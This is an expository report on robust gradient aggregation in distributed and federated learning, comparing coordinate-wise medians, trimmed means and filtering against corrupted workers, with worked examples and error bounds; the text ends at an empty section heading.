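# Robust averaging of gradients from corrupted workers: filtering, no-regret and GAN-based estimators compared

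## Averaging gradients when some workers send false ones

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on many computers at once. A central server keeps the model's parameters. The other machines, called workers, each hold part of the data and compute a gradient from it. The gradient is a vector with one entry per parameter, and it gives the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. The server averages the gradients and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. In federated learning, a common variant, the workers are often phones or personal computers, and the data stay with their owners.

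Some of the gradients may be wrong. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) lists crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable connections among the causes, and adds that devices outside the operator's control are open to coordinated attack. The literature calls a worker that may send anything "Byzantine", a term that goes back to a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues on failures in distributed computing. This report calls it a corrupted worker. A plain average has no protection against even one corrupted worker. The usual remedy is to change the aggregation rule, the function the server uses to turn the vectors it receives into one update.

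Three methods for robustly averaging gradients come from high-dimensional statistics. Filtering removes gradients that lie far out along the direction in which the gradients vary most. No-regret reweighting lowers the weights of suspicious gradients in many small steps. The third method fits a clean distribution with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a discriminator is trained to distinguish real samples from samples of the fitted model. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022; published at the AISTATS conference in 2023) compares the three as aggregation rules.

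A comparison of such rules has to cover their error, the fraction of corrupted workers they tolerate, how much computation they need and what the server must know beforehand. A rule with an excellent error guarantee can still be unusable if it needs too much computation or information the server lacks. In *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) write that modern neural networks typically have more than 2³⁰ parameters, about a billion, and that rules whose running time grows with the square of that number are too slow to use. They also object that standard filtering needs a threshold computed from the variance of clean gradients, which the server may be unable to measure when it receives clean and false gradients mixed together.

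### One round of training

Let m be the number of workers, n the number of data points on each, and d the number of parameters, so the model is a vector w with d entries. A loss function f(w; z) measures the error of the model w on a data point z. All mn data points come independently from the same distribution.

1. The server sends the current parameters wₜ to all m workers.
2. Each honest worker i computes the gradient of the loss at wₜ for every one of its n data points and returns the average of the n gradients, gᵢ. A corrupted worker returns whatever it likes.
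3. The server combines the m vectors into a single vector G. Under plain averaging, G = (g₁ + … + gₘ)/m.
4. The server updates the parameters to wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηG, where the step size η is a small positive number, and the next round begins.

The details vary between protocols. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), honest workers use a fresh random sample of their data in each round instead of all of it. In Zhu and colleagues' protocol, a worker may train its own copy of the model for a while and return the change in the parameters instead of the gradient in step 3. The aggregation problem is the same in each case. The server receives m vectors, most of them scattered around the right answer, and has to produce one vector from them.

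*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) shows that a single corrupted worker can make the average equal any vector U. If worker m is corrupted, it sends mU − (g₁ + … + gₘ₋₁), so the m vectors add up to mU and their average is U. If U is the true gradient with its sign reversed, the server moves in the direction that increases the loss. Unequal weights do not prevent this if they are fixed in advance and nonzero, because the attacker can divide by the corrupted worker's weight. The server could set that weight to zero, but it would first have to know which worker is corrupted.

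The construction requires the attacker to know the other gradients. An attacker who doesn't know them can still use a cruder but effective attack. A false vector of length R adds a vector of length R/m to the average, and R can be arbitrarily large.

### What the attacker may do

In each round, at most εm of the m workers are corrupted. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, count faults separately in each round, so the set of corrupted workers can change from one round to the next. A worker's record of correct messages is therefore little evidence that its next one will be correct. The attacker knows the whole system, including the aggregation rule and the vectors the honest workers send, and the corrupted workers can collude.

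Blanchard and colleagues consider a rule that selects, from the vectors received, the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. A single corrupted worker can do little against this rule, because a remote vector has a large sum and is not selected. Two or more can defeat it by colluding. All but one of them send vectors so remote that the overall average lands far from the honest gradients, and the last one sends that average. The sum of squared distances is smallest at the average, so the rule selects the last worker's vector.

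The server is assumed to be honest. Blanchard and colleagues assume a reliable server and point out that an operator could replicate it across several machines. Zhu and colleagues rule out collusion between server and workers, so the server cannot pose as a worker or hire workers. Lee and colleagues let the server keep only the outcome of its random draws secret, and they limit the attacker to polynomial-time computation.

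A single training round matches a statistical set-up that Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, call the strong contamination model. An adversary inspects the samples, removes up to a fraction ε of them and puts arbitrary points in their place. When the samples are gradients, this is step 3 of the training round. In Peter Huber's older, milder model, the adversary chooses a noise distribution without seeing the good samples and can only add points. A guarantee under strong contamination also holds in Huber's model.

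The threat model is pessimistic about accidental faults, since a broken phone's errors are not planned. It covers deliberate attacks less completely. Lee and colleagues caution that an attack might shift every update only slightly and still reach its goal, and a bound on the error of each average does not rule this out.

### Two kinds of variance

Honest gradients differ because the workers hold different data points, and this scatter can make false gradients hard to detect. How hard depends on how the scatter is measured. The covariance matrix Σ of a random vector g with mean μ is the expected value of (g − μ)(g − μ)ᵀ. This d × d matrix has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariances between pairs of coordinates elsewhere. The variance of g along a direction v, a vector of length 1, is vᵀΣv.

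The largest directional variance is the maximum of vᵀΣv over all unit vectors v, which equals the largest eigenvalue of Σ, also called its spectral norm. The total variance is the trace of Σ, the sum of its diagonal entries, and it equals the expected squared distance of g from its mean. Throughout, σ² is an upper bound on the variance of one data point's gradient in any direction.

The total variance can be much larger than the largest directional variance. In a standard Gaussian distribution, the d coordinates are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so Σ is the identity matrix. The variance is 1 in every direction, but the total variance is d. For a model with a billion parameters, the two measures therefore differ by a factor of a billion. Error bounds use their square roots, which differ by a factor of about 32,000. Yin and colleagues state their assumption in terms of total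 variance, and Zhu and colleagues in terms of the largest directional variance, so comparing their error bounds requires converting one measure into the other.

A worker's gradient is the mean of n independent terms, so its variance in any direction is at most σ²/n. The plain average over m honest workers has variance at most σ²/(mn) in any direction and at most dσ²/(mn) in total, so its typical distance from the true gradient is at most about σ√(d/(mn)). This distance is the sampling term, the part of the error that remains when no worker is corrupted.

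The same example shows why discarding unusually long vectors is not enough. Suppose d = 10,000 and honest gradients come from a standard Gaussian, with enough workers that measured variances match the true ones. An honest gradient lies about √d = 100 from the mean, although it typically strays by only 1 along any single direction. Now suppose a tenth of the workers all send the same vector, at distance 100 from the honest mean. Its length is typical, and it lies about 141 from a typical honest gradient, which is also the usual distance between two honest gradients. But the plain average moves by 0.1 × 100 = 10, ten times the honest spread in that direction. The total variance falls slightly, from 10,000 to 9,900, while the variance along the line from the honest mean to the false vector rises from 1 to about 901.

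According to Diakonikolas and Kane, the central difficulty of the field is that outliers in high dimension cannot be identified individually, even when together they move the mean a long way. Yin and colleagues likewise warn that false messages of moderate size are hard to detect and can still do significant damage.

### Breakdown point

The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest corrupted fraction at which its error can become arbitrarily large. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, trace the idea to Frank Hampel's 1968 thesis and give the finite-sample version as k/m, where k is the smallest number of the m points that must be altered to move the estimate arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is 1/m for the mean, since altering one point is enough, and 1/2 for the one-dimensional median.

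One half is also the highest possible breakdown point for any rule where adding the same vector to every input adds that vector to the output. Suppose half of the points lie near the origin and the other half form an identical pattern a distance λ away. Either half could be the honest one, but the output must be far from at least one of them, and λ can grow without limit. This bound doesn't apply to rules that ignore the data. Lecué and Lerasle (2017) note in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* that a constant estimator has a breakdown point of 1. A server that always outputs zero is perfectly robust in this sense, but it never updates the model.

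Zhu and colleagues apply the breakdown point to a whole training run, defining it as the smallest ε at which the expected distance between the final parameters and the best ones becomes infinite. Their theorems assume a parameter space of finite diameter, in which no distance can be infinite, so it seems better to read their breakdown points as the values of ε at which the error bounds diverge.

A rule can be nearly useless well before it breaks down. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) measure a rule's error as the squared distance between its output and the honest mean, divided by the total variance of the honest gradients. They prove that the worst-case error can be finite only if honest workers are in the majority, and that even then it is at least ε/(1 − 2ε) for every rule, where ε is the fraction of corrupted workers. This lower bound is 1/3 at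 ε = 0.2, 2 at ε = 0.4 and 24.5 at ε = 0.49.

Adding workers does not remove the corruption term, the part of the error that the corrupted fraction causes. Suppose the honest value is a single number whose variance is known only to be at most σ². In one case the value is always 0. In another it is 0 with probability 1 − ε and σ/√ε with probability ε, which gives a mean of σ√ε and a variance just below σ². An attacker who controls a fraction ε of the workers can make the first case look exactly like the second. The server then receives the same numbers in both cases, so its estimate must be off by at least σ√ε/2 in one of them. Diakonikolas and Kane give σ√ε as the best possible order of error in any dimension when the largest directional variance is bounded. When each worker averages n data points, the order becomes σ√(ε/n).

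### Ten gradients in the plane

The later calculations use a constructed example small enough to work through by hand, with ten workers and two parameters. The eight honest gradients are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), each sent by two workers. The two corrupted workers both send (0, 6), so ε = 0.2.

| | Eight honest gradients | All ten gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0, 0) | (0, 1.2) |
| Horizontal variance | 0.5 | 0.4 |
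| Vertical variance | 0.5 | 6.16 |
| Largest directional variance | 0.5 | 6.16 |
| Total variance | 1 | 6.56 |

The two coordinates have zero covariance in both columns, so the largest variance in any direction is the larger of the horizontal and vertical variances. The honest gradients have a variance of 0.5 in every direction. Across all ten gradients, the vertical variance is about fifteen times the horizontal variance.

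The plain average misses the honest mean by 1.2, more than the length of any honest gradient. If the corrupted workers send (0, 60) instead, it misses by 12. Of the vertical variance of 6.16, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 comes from the scatter of the honest gradients, and 0.2 × 0.8 × 6² = 5.76 comes from the gap between the honest group and the corrupted pair. In two dimensions, the corrupted pair is easy to see on a plot. With thousands of coordinates, honest gradients can be as long as the corrupted ones, so length no longer identifies the pair and the server has to find the direction in which the gap shows.

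## Why the coordinate-wise median loses accuracy as the dimension grows

When each worker reports a single number and fewer than half of the workers are corrupted, the median always stays within the range of the honest values, however extreme the false ones are. The simplest way to extend it to gradients is to take the median of each of the d coordinates separately. This works well in two dimensions but badly in a model with thousands of parameters.

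### Rules that work one coordinate at a time

The coordinate-wise median of m gradients is the vector whose k-th entry is the median of the gradients' k-th entries. To compute the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, the server picks a parameter β below 1/2, drops the largest βm and smallest βm values in each coordinate, and averages the rest. Since β must be at least the corrupted fraction ε, the trimmed mean requires an upper bound on ε, which the median does not.

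The coordinate-wise median makes no error on the ten gradients in the plane. The vertical entries are −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 6 and 6, and the two middle values are both 0. The horizontal median is also 0. The result stays the same if the corrupted pair sends (0, 60) instead of (0, 6). The trimmed mean with β = 0.2 drops both sixes and both −1s, so it averages 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 and has an error of 1/3. The plain average has an error of 1.2.

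Yin and colleagues proved guarantees for gradient descent with both rules. For the median they make two assumptions about the gradient of one data point. Its total variance is at most V², and the absolute skewness of each coordinate is at most S. The absolute skewness of a random number X with mean μ is the expected value of |X − μ|³ divided by the 3/2 power of the variance, so it is large when rare, extreme values account for most of the variance. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at no less than a fixed rate in every direction, the final parameters lie within a constant multiple of Δ of the best ones. Up to constants and logarithms,

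Δ = V · (ε/√n + √(d/(mn)) + S/n).

The ε/√n term comes from corruption, and the √(d/(mn)) term comes from sampling. The S/n term appears because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. Averaging over more data points makes the distribution of a worker's gradient more symmetric, so this gap shrinks as n grows.

The trimmed mean's error bound has no S/n term, but it requires the stronger assumption that every coordinate is sub-exponential. This means that large deviations become rare at least as fast as under an exponential distribution, so all moments are finite. The bound is of order vd(β/√n + 1/√(mn)), where v measures the width of the distribution.

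Yin and colleagues call these rates order-optimal in ε, n and m for strongly convex losses, treating d as a constant. For the median, this requires n to be at least of order m. They note that the dependence on d may not be optimal. In one of their examples, a linear regression whose inputs have independent entries of +1 or −1, the total variance of the gradient is (d − 1)‖w − w*‖² + dτ², where w* is the true parameter vector and τ² is the variance of the noise. V therefore grows like √d, and the median's corruption term becomes ε√(d/n). The theorem for the median also requires m to exceed 4d times a logarithmic factor, so a model with a billion parameters would need more than four billion workers.

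The experiments used a milder attack than the theorems allow. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, the corrupted workers replaced each label y by 9 − y and then computed their gradients correctly from the false labels. With 40 workers and ε = 0.05, a logistic regression reached 76.8% accuracy under plain averaging, 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean, against 88.0% without corruption. A small neural network trained by ten workers, one of them corrupted, reached 77.3%, 87.4% and 90.7% under the same three rules, against 94.3% without corruption. Both rules clearly help against this kind of fault, although the network trained with the median was still about seven points less accurate than without corruption. However, the corrupted workers did not choose their vectors to exploit the aggregation rule, so the experiments are weak evidence about the worst case.

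### A small error in every coordinate

Suppose the honest gradients are Gaussian, with independent coordinates of variance σ², and there are enough workers that sampling error is negligible. A tenth of the workers are corrupted and send vectors whose entries all lie far above the honest mean. In each coordinate, half of all workers fall below the median. These workers are all honest, and they make up 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.556 of the honest group. The median is therefore at the 0.556 quantile of the honest distribution, about 0.14σ above the honest mean.

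An error of 0.14σ is small for one coordinate, but each corrupted worker sends d entries, so the same tenth of the workers can shift all d medians by this amount at once. The whole vector then moves by a Euclidean distance of 0.14σ√d, which is 14σ for d = 10,000 and about 4,400σ for a billion parameters. For a small corrupted fraction ε, the distance is about 1.25εσ√d.

The false entries do not have to be large, because any value more than 0.14σ above the mean moves the median just as far. If the corrupted workers set every entry to σ above the mean, the attack matches the earlier example with d = 10,000, in which the plain average moved by 10σ. The median still moves by 14σ, so it does worse than the plain average.

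Trimming does not solve the problem either. If the false entries are far above the honest ones, the trimmed mean with β = 0.1 removes all of them, but also the lowest ninth of the honest entries. The average of the remaining entries is 0.21σ too high in each coordinate, which gives an error of 21σ in Euclidean norm over 10,000 coordinates.

The geometric median has the same weakness, although it does not work coordinate by coordinate. It is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the gradients. Each gradient pulls on this point with equal strength, however far away it is, and the pulls cancel at the minimum. If all the corrupted gradients lie very far away in one direction, they pull in that direction with total strength ε. The honest gradients surround the point at a distance of about σ√d, almost at right angles to that direction, so only a small part of their pull opposes the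 corruption. When the point is a distance x from the honest mean, this part is (1 − ε)x/√(x² + dσ²). For ε = 0.1, the pulls balance at x ≈ 0.11σ√d. Diakonikolas and Kane state that both kinds of median can have an error of order ε√d on standard Gaussian data. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) credits the result for the geometric median to Lai, Rao and Vempala.

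| Rule | Error on the ten gradients (ε = 0.2) | Error with Gaussian gradients and far-out attackers (ε = 0.1, d = 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.2 | no limit |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0 | 14σ |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean, β = ε | 0.33 | 21σ |
| Geometric median | 0.58 | 11σ |

All three robust rules keep the error finite, which the plain average cannot do. Their breakdown points say nothing about the factor √d.

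### When only the variance has a bound

Gaussian gradients suit the median because a Gaussian distribution is symmetric, so its median equals its mean. The coordinate-wise rules can do worse if the server knows only that the variance in every direction is at most σ². Zhu and colleagues give a lower bound of order σ√(εd) on the error in this case.

A two-point distribution shows why the coordinate-wise median loses accuracy as the dimension grows. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) uses distributions of this type to show how a rare value can determine the mean. Let each entry of an honest gradient independently be σ/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise, the same distribution used earlier for a single number. Because the entries are independent, the variance stays below σ² in every direction. The true gradient has d entries, each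 equal to σ√ε, so its length is σ√(εd).

In each coordinate, the great majority of workers send 0, so the median is 0 even without any corrupted workers. If the corrupted workers also send zeros, the trimmed mean with β = ε drops every nonzero entry and returns 0 as well. For ε = 0.1 and d = 10,000, the true gradient has length 32σ but the server's update is zero, so the model does not move.

The coordinate-wise rules lose accuracy because they discard a different set of workers in each coordinate. Each honest gradient has about 1,000 nonzero entries, and these rules discard all of those entries, although no single worker looks unusual. Discarding any tenth of the workers entirely would have changed the average far less.

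This lower bound is consistent with Yin and colleagues' rate, whose corruption term grows with ε instead of √ε. Each entry in the example has absolute skewness of about 1/√ε, so a fixed bound on the skewness, which their rate assumes, excludes the example once ε is small enough. Zhu and colleagues object that such conditions are hard to verify and unlikely to hold in practice. They also state the σ√(εd) bound for the geometric median, citing earlier work. The two-point example does not establish that bound, because its honest gradients all lie at nearly the same distance from their mean, and the balance of pulls gives an error of only ε√d.

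### Small variance in every direction

The coordinate-wise median limits the error along each of the d coordinate axes, but an attacker can shift the gradients in a direction between them. When every false entry is σ above the mean, each coordinate's variance across all workers is 0.99σ², slightly less than without the attack. The large variance found earlier for this attack appears only along the diagonal, the direction in which all coordinates increase equally.

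One solution is to require a good median in every direction. The Tukey median takes this approach, and for Gaussian data its error is of order ε regardless of the dimension. But according to Diakonikolas and Kane, computing it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast for large d. They also describe a method that estimates the mean along a list of directions and combines the results, but the list grows exponentially with d.

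Variance is much easier to check. The largest variance in any direction is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which standard linear algebra can compute without checking each direction. A small value also guarantees a good average, whatever the shape of the distribution.

A weighting is a set of nonnegative weights on the m workers that sum to 1. Let p and q be weightings with means μ_p and μ_q, and with variances in every direction of at most σ₁² and σ₂², respectively. Their overlap consists of the smaller of each worker's two weights. Suppose the overlap sums to 1 − δ. Rescaling it to sum to 1 gives a third weighting, r, with mean μ_r. The bound then follows in four steps.

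1. The weighting p consists of the overlap, with share 1 − δ, and a remainder with share δ and mean μ_s. Its mean therefore lies at a distance δ‖μ_s − μ_r‖ from μ_r.
2. Along the line from μ_r to μ_s, the gap between the two parts alone contributes δ(1 − δ)‖μ_s − μ_r‖² to the variance of p. The total is at most σ₁², so ‖μ_s − μ_r‖ is at most σ₁/√(δ(1 − δ)).
3. Multiplying by δ gives ‖μ_p − μ_r‖ ≤ σ₁√(δ/(1 − δ)).
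4. The same argument for q gives ‖μ_q − μ_r‖ ≤ σ₂√(δ/(1 − δ)), and adding the two distances gives

‖μ_p − μ_q‖ ≤ (σ₁ + σ₂)√(δ/(1 − δ)).

*Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020) states the bound with exactly this constant. The dimension does not appear in the bound.

To apply the bound, let p give each of the (1 − ε)m honest workers weight 1/((1 − ε)m), and let q be the server's own weighting. The server does not know p, but it can cap every weight in q at that same value. Then q can exceed p only on the corrupted workers, whose total weight in q is at most ε/(1 − ε). Using this value for δ in the bound, the distance between the two means is at most (σ₁ + σ₂)√(ε/(1 − 2ε)). If both variances are at most σ² and ε = 0.1, the distance is at most 0.71σ for any number of parameters.

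As Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt put it, the server therefore only has to find a large subset of the data with small covariance, and it does not have to identify the corrupted workers. A corrupted gradient may remain in the subset as long as the variance stays small. In the ten-gradient example, suppose the server keeps one of the corrupted gradients and drops the other along with one copy of (0, −1). The remaining eight gradients have a vertical variance of 4.11, and all but 1/8 of them are honest. The bound on the error is 1.03, and the actual error is 0.875. Replacing the remaining corrupted gradient with the dropped honest one lowers the vertical variance to 0.5 and the error to 0.

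A suitable subset always exists when the honest gradients have small variance, because the honest workers form one. Trying every subset is infeasible, since there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 80 workers out of 100. Giving each worker a continuous weight avoids this search, but the largest directional variance is not a convex function of the weights, so a descent method could in principle stop at a poor solution.

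### The error that remains

Even a server that could search all the subsets would make some error, because corrupted workers can shift the average without raising the variance above what the server must tolerate. Diakonikolas and Kane show that to move the average by s in some direction, a fraction ε of the workers must send gradients that lie s/ε away on average in that direction. This adds about ε(s/ε)² = s²/ε to the variance. If s = σ√ε, the false gradients lie σ/√ε away and add only about σ². For ε = 0.1, they lie 3.2σ away and shift the average by 0.32σ.

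The server cannot safely discard gradients at that distance, because honest ones may lie there too, as in the earlier pair of indistinguishable cases. Larger attacks quickly become visible because the variance they add grows with the square of the shift in the average, so moving the average ten times as far adds about 100σ² to the variance.

*Beyond Catoni* (2023) shows that if an adversary may replace any fraction ε of the data, the best achievable worst-case error in one dimension with unlimited data is about σ√(2ε) for small ε. In d dimensions, this error is larger by a factor of √(2d/(d + 1)), which never exceeds √2, and the paper constructs an estimator that attains it for ε up to 1/3. At ε = 0.1, the leading term is 0.45σ for one parameter and at most 0.63σ for any number of parameters. With the coordinate-wise rules, by contrast, the error grows by a factor of √d.

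The limit on accuracy is of order σ√ε when the variance is only assumed to be bounded, and of order εσ when the data are Gaussian with known covariance. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2020) study cases in between in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*. If the covariance is the identity matrix and the k-th central moments are bounded, the corruption term is of order ε^(1−1/k). For k = 4 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.03 instead of 0.1, up to constants. They add that hardness results suggest an efficient algorithm needs such knowledge of the covariance to improve on √ε, and a server that has only an upper bound on the variance of the gradients lacks it.

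## Filtering: removing gradients along the direction of largest variance

Filtering efficiently finds a weighting of the workers under which their gradients have small variance in every direction, which guarantees a good average. Ilias Diakonikolas, Gautam Kamath, Daniel Kane, Jerry Li, Ankur Moitra and Alistair Stewart introduced it in 2016, in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*. That paper also gave a second method, based on convex programming, which needed fewer samples but relied on an algorithm too slow for practical use. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, a follow-up by Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) first presented in 2017, showed that the filter can work with about as few samples as any method.

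The original filter finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, picks a cutoff along it, and deletes every gradient beyond the cutoff. When the server knows only a bound on the variance, the filter draws the cutoff at random, favoring high values, so that on average it deletes more corrupted gradients than honest ones. A later, soft version lowers the weights of suspicious gradients instead, which removes the randomness. Hopkins, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization*, credit the soft version to Jacob Steinhardt's 2018 work. Zhu, Wang and colleagues use this version for gradients.

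### The algorithm

To keep the formulas short, we assume that each worker holds one data point (n = 1) and that σ² also bounds the variance of the honest gradients the server receives. For larger n, σ becomes σ/√n throughout. Every worker starts with the same weight, qᵢ = 1/m, and the server chooses a threshold ξ.

1. Compute the weighted mean μ = q₁g₁ + … + qₘgₘ and the covariance matrix of the gradients under the same weights.
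2. Find the unit vector v along which the variance is largest, and call that variance λ. If λ is at most ξ, stop and return μ.
3. Give each worker the outlier score sᵢ = (v · (gᵢ − μ))², the squared distance of its gradient from the weighted mean, measured along v. The weighted average of the scores is λ.
4. Multiply each weight qᵢ by 1 − sᵢ/s_max, where s_max is the largest score among the workers that still have any weight.
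5. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and go back to the first step.

The worker with the largest score always drops to zero weight, and a worker with a score near zero keeps almost everything. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt set the threshold to

ξ = 2(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)² · σ².

In the ten-gradient example, ε = 0.2 and σ² = 0.5, so ξ is about 2.22. The weighted mean is (0, 1.2), and the largest variance is 6.16, in the vertical direction. This variance exceeds ξ, so the server has to take a step.

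| Gradient | Workers | Outlier score | Factor | New weight per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 4 | 1.44 | 0.938 | 0.128 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0.04 | 0.998 | 0.136 |
| (0, −1) | 2 | 4.84 | 0.790 | 0.108 |
| (0, 6) | 2 | 23.04 | 0 | 0 |

This step removes both corrupted gradients. The largest variance falls to 0.51 and is now in the horizontal direction. The server returns (0, 0.057), reducing the error from 1.2 to about 0.06. Some error remains because the corrupted pair had pulled the mean upward, so the two honest workers at (0, −1) were farther from it than the two at (0, 1) and lost more weight.

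One step is not always enough, because the corrupted workers can spread out over several directions. Suppose they send (0, 6) and (5, 0) instead. The first step removes (0, 6) but leaves (5, 0) with most of its weight, since that gradient lies almost at right angles to the direction of largest variance. The largest variance is then 2.75, which is still above the threshold, and its direction is now nearly horizontal. A second step removes (5, 0), and the error ends up at about 0.03. The server therefore has to recompute the direction after every step, as Lee and colleagues point out. According to Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, any direction with at least 0.9 of the largest variance will do, though the error increases by a constant factor.

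### Why the corrupted workers lose more weight

The filter takes weight from honest workers as well as corrupted ones, but the proof shows that, as long as λ is above the threshold, the corrupted workers together lose at least as much weight as the honest ones. Versions of this argument appear in most papers on filtering, and Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt tightened it to cover every ε below 1/2.

We count only how much of the original weight is removed, ignoring the rescaling in the fifth step. In one step, each worker loses weight in proportion to qᵢsᵢ, and the qᵢsᵢ sum to λ. So it is enough to show that the honest workers contribute at most λ/2 to this sum.

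Assume the claim has held in all earlier steps. The corrupted workers started with only ε of the weight, so the honest workers have lost at most ε and still hold at least 1 − 2ε of the original weight. After rescaling, the corrupted workers' share is at most ε. The honest workers' contribution to λ has two parts.

1. The scatter of the honest gradients around their own weighted mean. With equal weights it would be at most σ². Uneven weights can raise it, but only by a limited factor, because the honest group has lost so little. This part is at most σ²(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε).
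2. The gap between the honest weighted mean and the overall mean μ. This gap exists only because the corrupted gradients pull μ away. They hold at most a share ε of the weight, so they must lie much further from μ than the honest mean does, and most of the variance that the gap causes is theirs. The honest part of it is at most ελ.

In total, the honest contribution is at most σ²(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) + ελ. Setting this equal to λ/2 and solving for λ gives the threshold ξ, which explains its form. When λ is above ξ, the honest contribution is below λ/2, so the claim also holds for the next step.

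In the ten-gradient example, the first part is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the second is 0.8 × 1.2² ≈ 1.15. The honest workers account for 1.55 of the 6.16 total, about a quarter. The filter removes 0.067 of the original weight from them and 0.2 from the corrupted pair.

The same argument limits the number of steps. Each step reduces at least one worker's weight to zero, which removes 1/m of the original weight. The total loss can't exceed 2ε, so the filter stops after at most 2εm steps. With 100 workers, 20 of them corrupted, it takes at most 40 steps. If all the corrupted workers have been removed by then, only honest workers still have weight, and by the inequality above the variance of their gradients can't exceed ξ.

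The proof requires all workers to start with equal weights. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt warn that from a bad starting point the filter may fail even when ε is small. Each step only multiplies the weights, so an honest worker that starts with almost no weight cannot recover.

The filter also does not use the weight cap of 1/((1 − ε)m) from the previous section. In the example, the cap would be 0.125, and six of the eight honest workers end up slightly above it. This does no harm, because the count of lost weight already guarantees a large overlap with the honest workers.

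### The error after one round

When the filter stops, the corrupted workers hold at most a share ε of the weight, and the variance is at most ξ in every direction. By the small-variance argument, μ then lies within √(ξε/(1 − ε)) of the honest workers' weighted mean. That mean in turn lies within σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε)) of their plain average, since they have lost so little weight. Inserting the value of ξ and adding the two distances gives an error of at most

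σ · (√(ε/(1 − 2ε)) + √(2ε)/(1 − 2ε)),

which is no more than 2.42 · σ√ε/(1 − 2ε). The number of parameters does not appear. For small ε, this matches the order σ√ε that no rule can improve on when it knows only a bound on the variance.

The table compares the bound with one that Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt quote for an idealised estimator. This estimator picks the distribution closest to the data among all those with variance at most σ² in every direction, however long that takes to compute. Its error is at most σ√(8ε/(1 − 2ε)).

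| Corrupted fraction ε | Threshold ξ | Error bound of the filter | Error bound of the idealised estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.06σ² | 0.25σ | 0.29σ |
| 0.1 | 2.81σ² | 0.91σ | 1.00σ |
| 0.2 | 4.44σ² | 1.63σ | 1.63σ |
| 0.3 | 8.75σ² | 2.80σ | 2.45σ |
| 0.4 | 30σ² | 5.89σ | 4.00σ |
| 0.45 | 110σ² | 11.6σ | 6.00σ |

The filter's bound is finite for every ε below 1/2, so the filter has a breakdown point of 1/2, the highest possible. Hopkins and colleagues, who analyse the filter as a regret-minimising method, independently proved the same breakdown point. Many analyses cover a much smaller range of ε. For example, Hopkins and colleagues assume in their main theorem that ε is at most 1/10, and Lee and colleagues assume it is below 1/12.

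A breakdown point of 1/2 is less useful than it sounds, because at ε = 0.45 the server has to tolerate 110 times the honest variance and the guarantee is nearly twice as loose as the idealised one. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt say it is an open problem whether an efficient algorithm can match the order of the idealised bound all the way up to 1/2.

### The sampling term

So far the target has been the average of the honest gradients that arrived. The server really wants the true gradient, which it would get only from unlimited data. Zhu, Wang and colleagues bound the distance to this target. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, the error is at most

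σ · (√ε/(1 − 2ε) + √(d log(d/δ)/m)).

The first term comes from corruption and the second from sampling. This result requires multiplying the threshold by 1 + d log(d/δ)/(mε), because the largest measured variance of honest gradients exceeds the true variance when there are few of them. If 80 honest workers send Gaussian gradients with 10,000 independent coordinates, the largest variance that the server measures among them is about 150σ², although the true variance is σ² in every direction. A filter with a threshold of a few σ² would keep deleting honest workers.

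With d = 10,000, m = 100, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the threshold grows by a factor of about 6,100. Ignoring constants, the corruption term is 0.75σ and the sampling term is 35σ. The coordinate-wise median can have a corruption term of σ√(εd), or 45σ, so the filter's guarantee is only slightly better with 100 workers. With a million workers, the filter's sampling term drops to 0.35σ, while the median's corruption term stays at 45σ.

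In general, the filter's sampling term divided by the median's corruption term is √(log(d/δ)/(εm)), which depends on the dimension d only through a logarithm. The filter's bound is therefore clearly better only when the number of corrupted workers, εm, is much larger than log(d/δ). These are worst-case bounds, and the filter may well do better in practice than its bound suggests.

Diakonikolas and colleagues express the same limit as a sample size. The filter needs on the order of (d/ε) log d samples to bring the total error down to the order of σ√ε with probability 9/10. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.2, that is about 460,000 samples, again up to a constant. They note that no method could improve on this rate by more than the log d factor.

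Zhu, Wang and colleagues also give a second choice of threshold, which replaces d log(d/δ) in the sampling term by d log d + log(1/δ). The difference matters when δ is tiny, meaning that the guarantee must hold with near certainty. But this guarantee covers only corrupted fractions below an unspecified constant, so nobody has shown that the breakdown point is still 1/2.

### A smaller error for Gaussian-like gradients

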